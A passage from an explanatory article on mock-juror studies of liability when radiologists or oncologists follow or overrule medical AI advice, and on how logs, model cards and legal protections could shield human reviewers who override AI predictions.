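The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the bleed, and at most slightly more leniently when it had missed it. Participants were also more lenient when they were given information about the AI's errors.

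The team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

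When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist did two, a difference of 22 percentage points with a plausible range of about 11 to 33. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the figure for two readings is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI. Nobody yet knows whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the problem. Participants read a short text alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case.

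A third experiment suggests a smaller penalty. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed by her chemotherapy. Her doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either a standard or a non-standard dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

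When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated a doctor who accepted it as more reasonable than one who rejected it. Average ratings for accepting and rejecting were 5.45 and 4.74 among Americans, and 6.03 and 5.31 among German doctors. A doctor who rejected this advice also departed from standard care, so the lower ratings could reflect rejecting the AI's advice, departing from standard care, or both. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings.

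A fairer test of disagreement compares two doctors who both gave the standard dose, one with the AI's support and one against its advice. Americans rated them 5.45 and 5.03, and German adults 5.24 and 4.94. German doctors rated them 6.03 and 5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Disagreeing with the AI therefore seems to lower a doctor's rating, but much less than in the brain-bleed case. One likely reason is that the AI was clearly right about the bleed, while participants could not be sure which dose was better.

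### Protecting people who record disagreement

These experiments show why radiologists might hide their disagreements with the AI or give in to it, but none measured whether they do. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face unnecessary scans and worry. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a radiologist who overrules the AI leaves evidence that a lawyer can use.

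Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of overrides. Patients sue after something has gone wrong, so a court rarely hears about the times a doctor was right to ignore the AI. A fraud investigation at the first benefits office would have the same problem. Four out of five overrides there were right under model 1.0, but the investigation would concentrate on the ones that were wrong. A reviewer accused over one of those cases could use the log and the second checks to show how often the team was right.

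Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the prediction might help too, since mock jurors judged the radiologist who read the scan twice less harshly. In the benefits office, the log would show that a reviewer had examined the application independently. But this could also backfire, because the log would also show when a reviewer first found no problem and then gave in to a wrong flag. The office might still want this evidence, because it shows how often reviewers abandon correct decisions after seeing the prediction.

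The model card can also protect reviewers. If it shows that 40 per cent of a model's flags are wrong, a court is less likely to think a reviewer was reckless to reject one. The card helps only if the office can produce the version that was in force at the time.

The employer could promise in writing not to punish reviewers who honestly override a prediction and record why, even if they turn out to be wrong, and to cover their legal costs. The promise should also protect reviewers who accept a prediction after a proper check, because otherwise it would push people towards overrides. It should exclude false entries and deliberate misconduct.

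Legal protection is harder to design, because a law that kept decision logs secret would encourage frank entries but leave applicants without evidence. American law offers two partial models. Pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps hospitals' reports to recognised safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but does not protect the patient's medical record. A similar division could work for AI systems. The applicant could see the log entry on her case, while the law would protect a reviewer's later report on why the screen made the tenancy agreement easy to miss.
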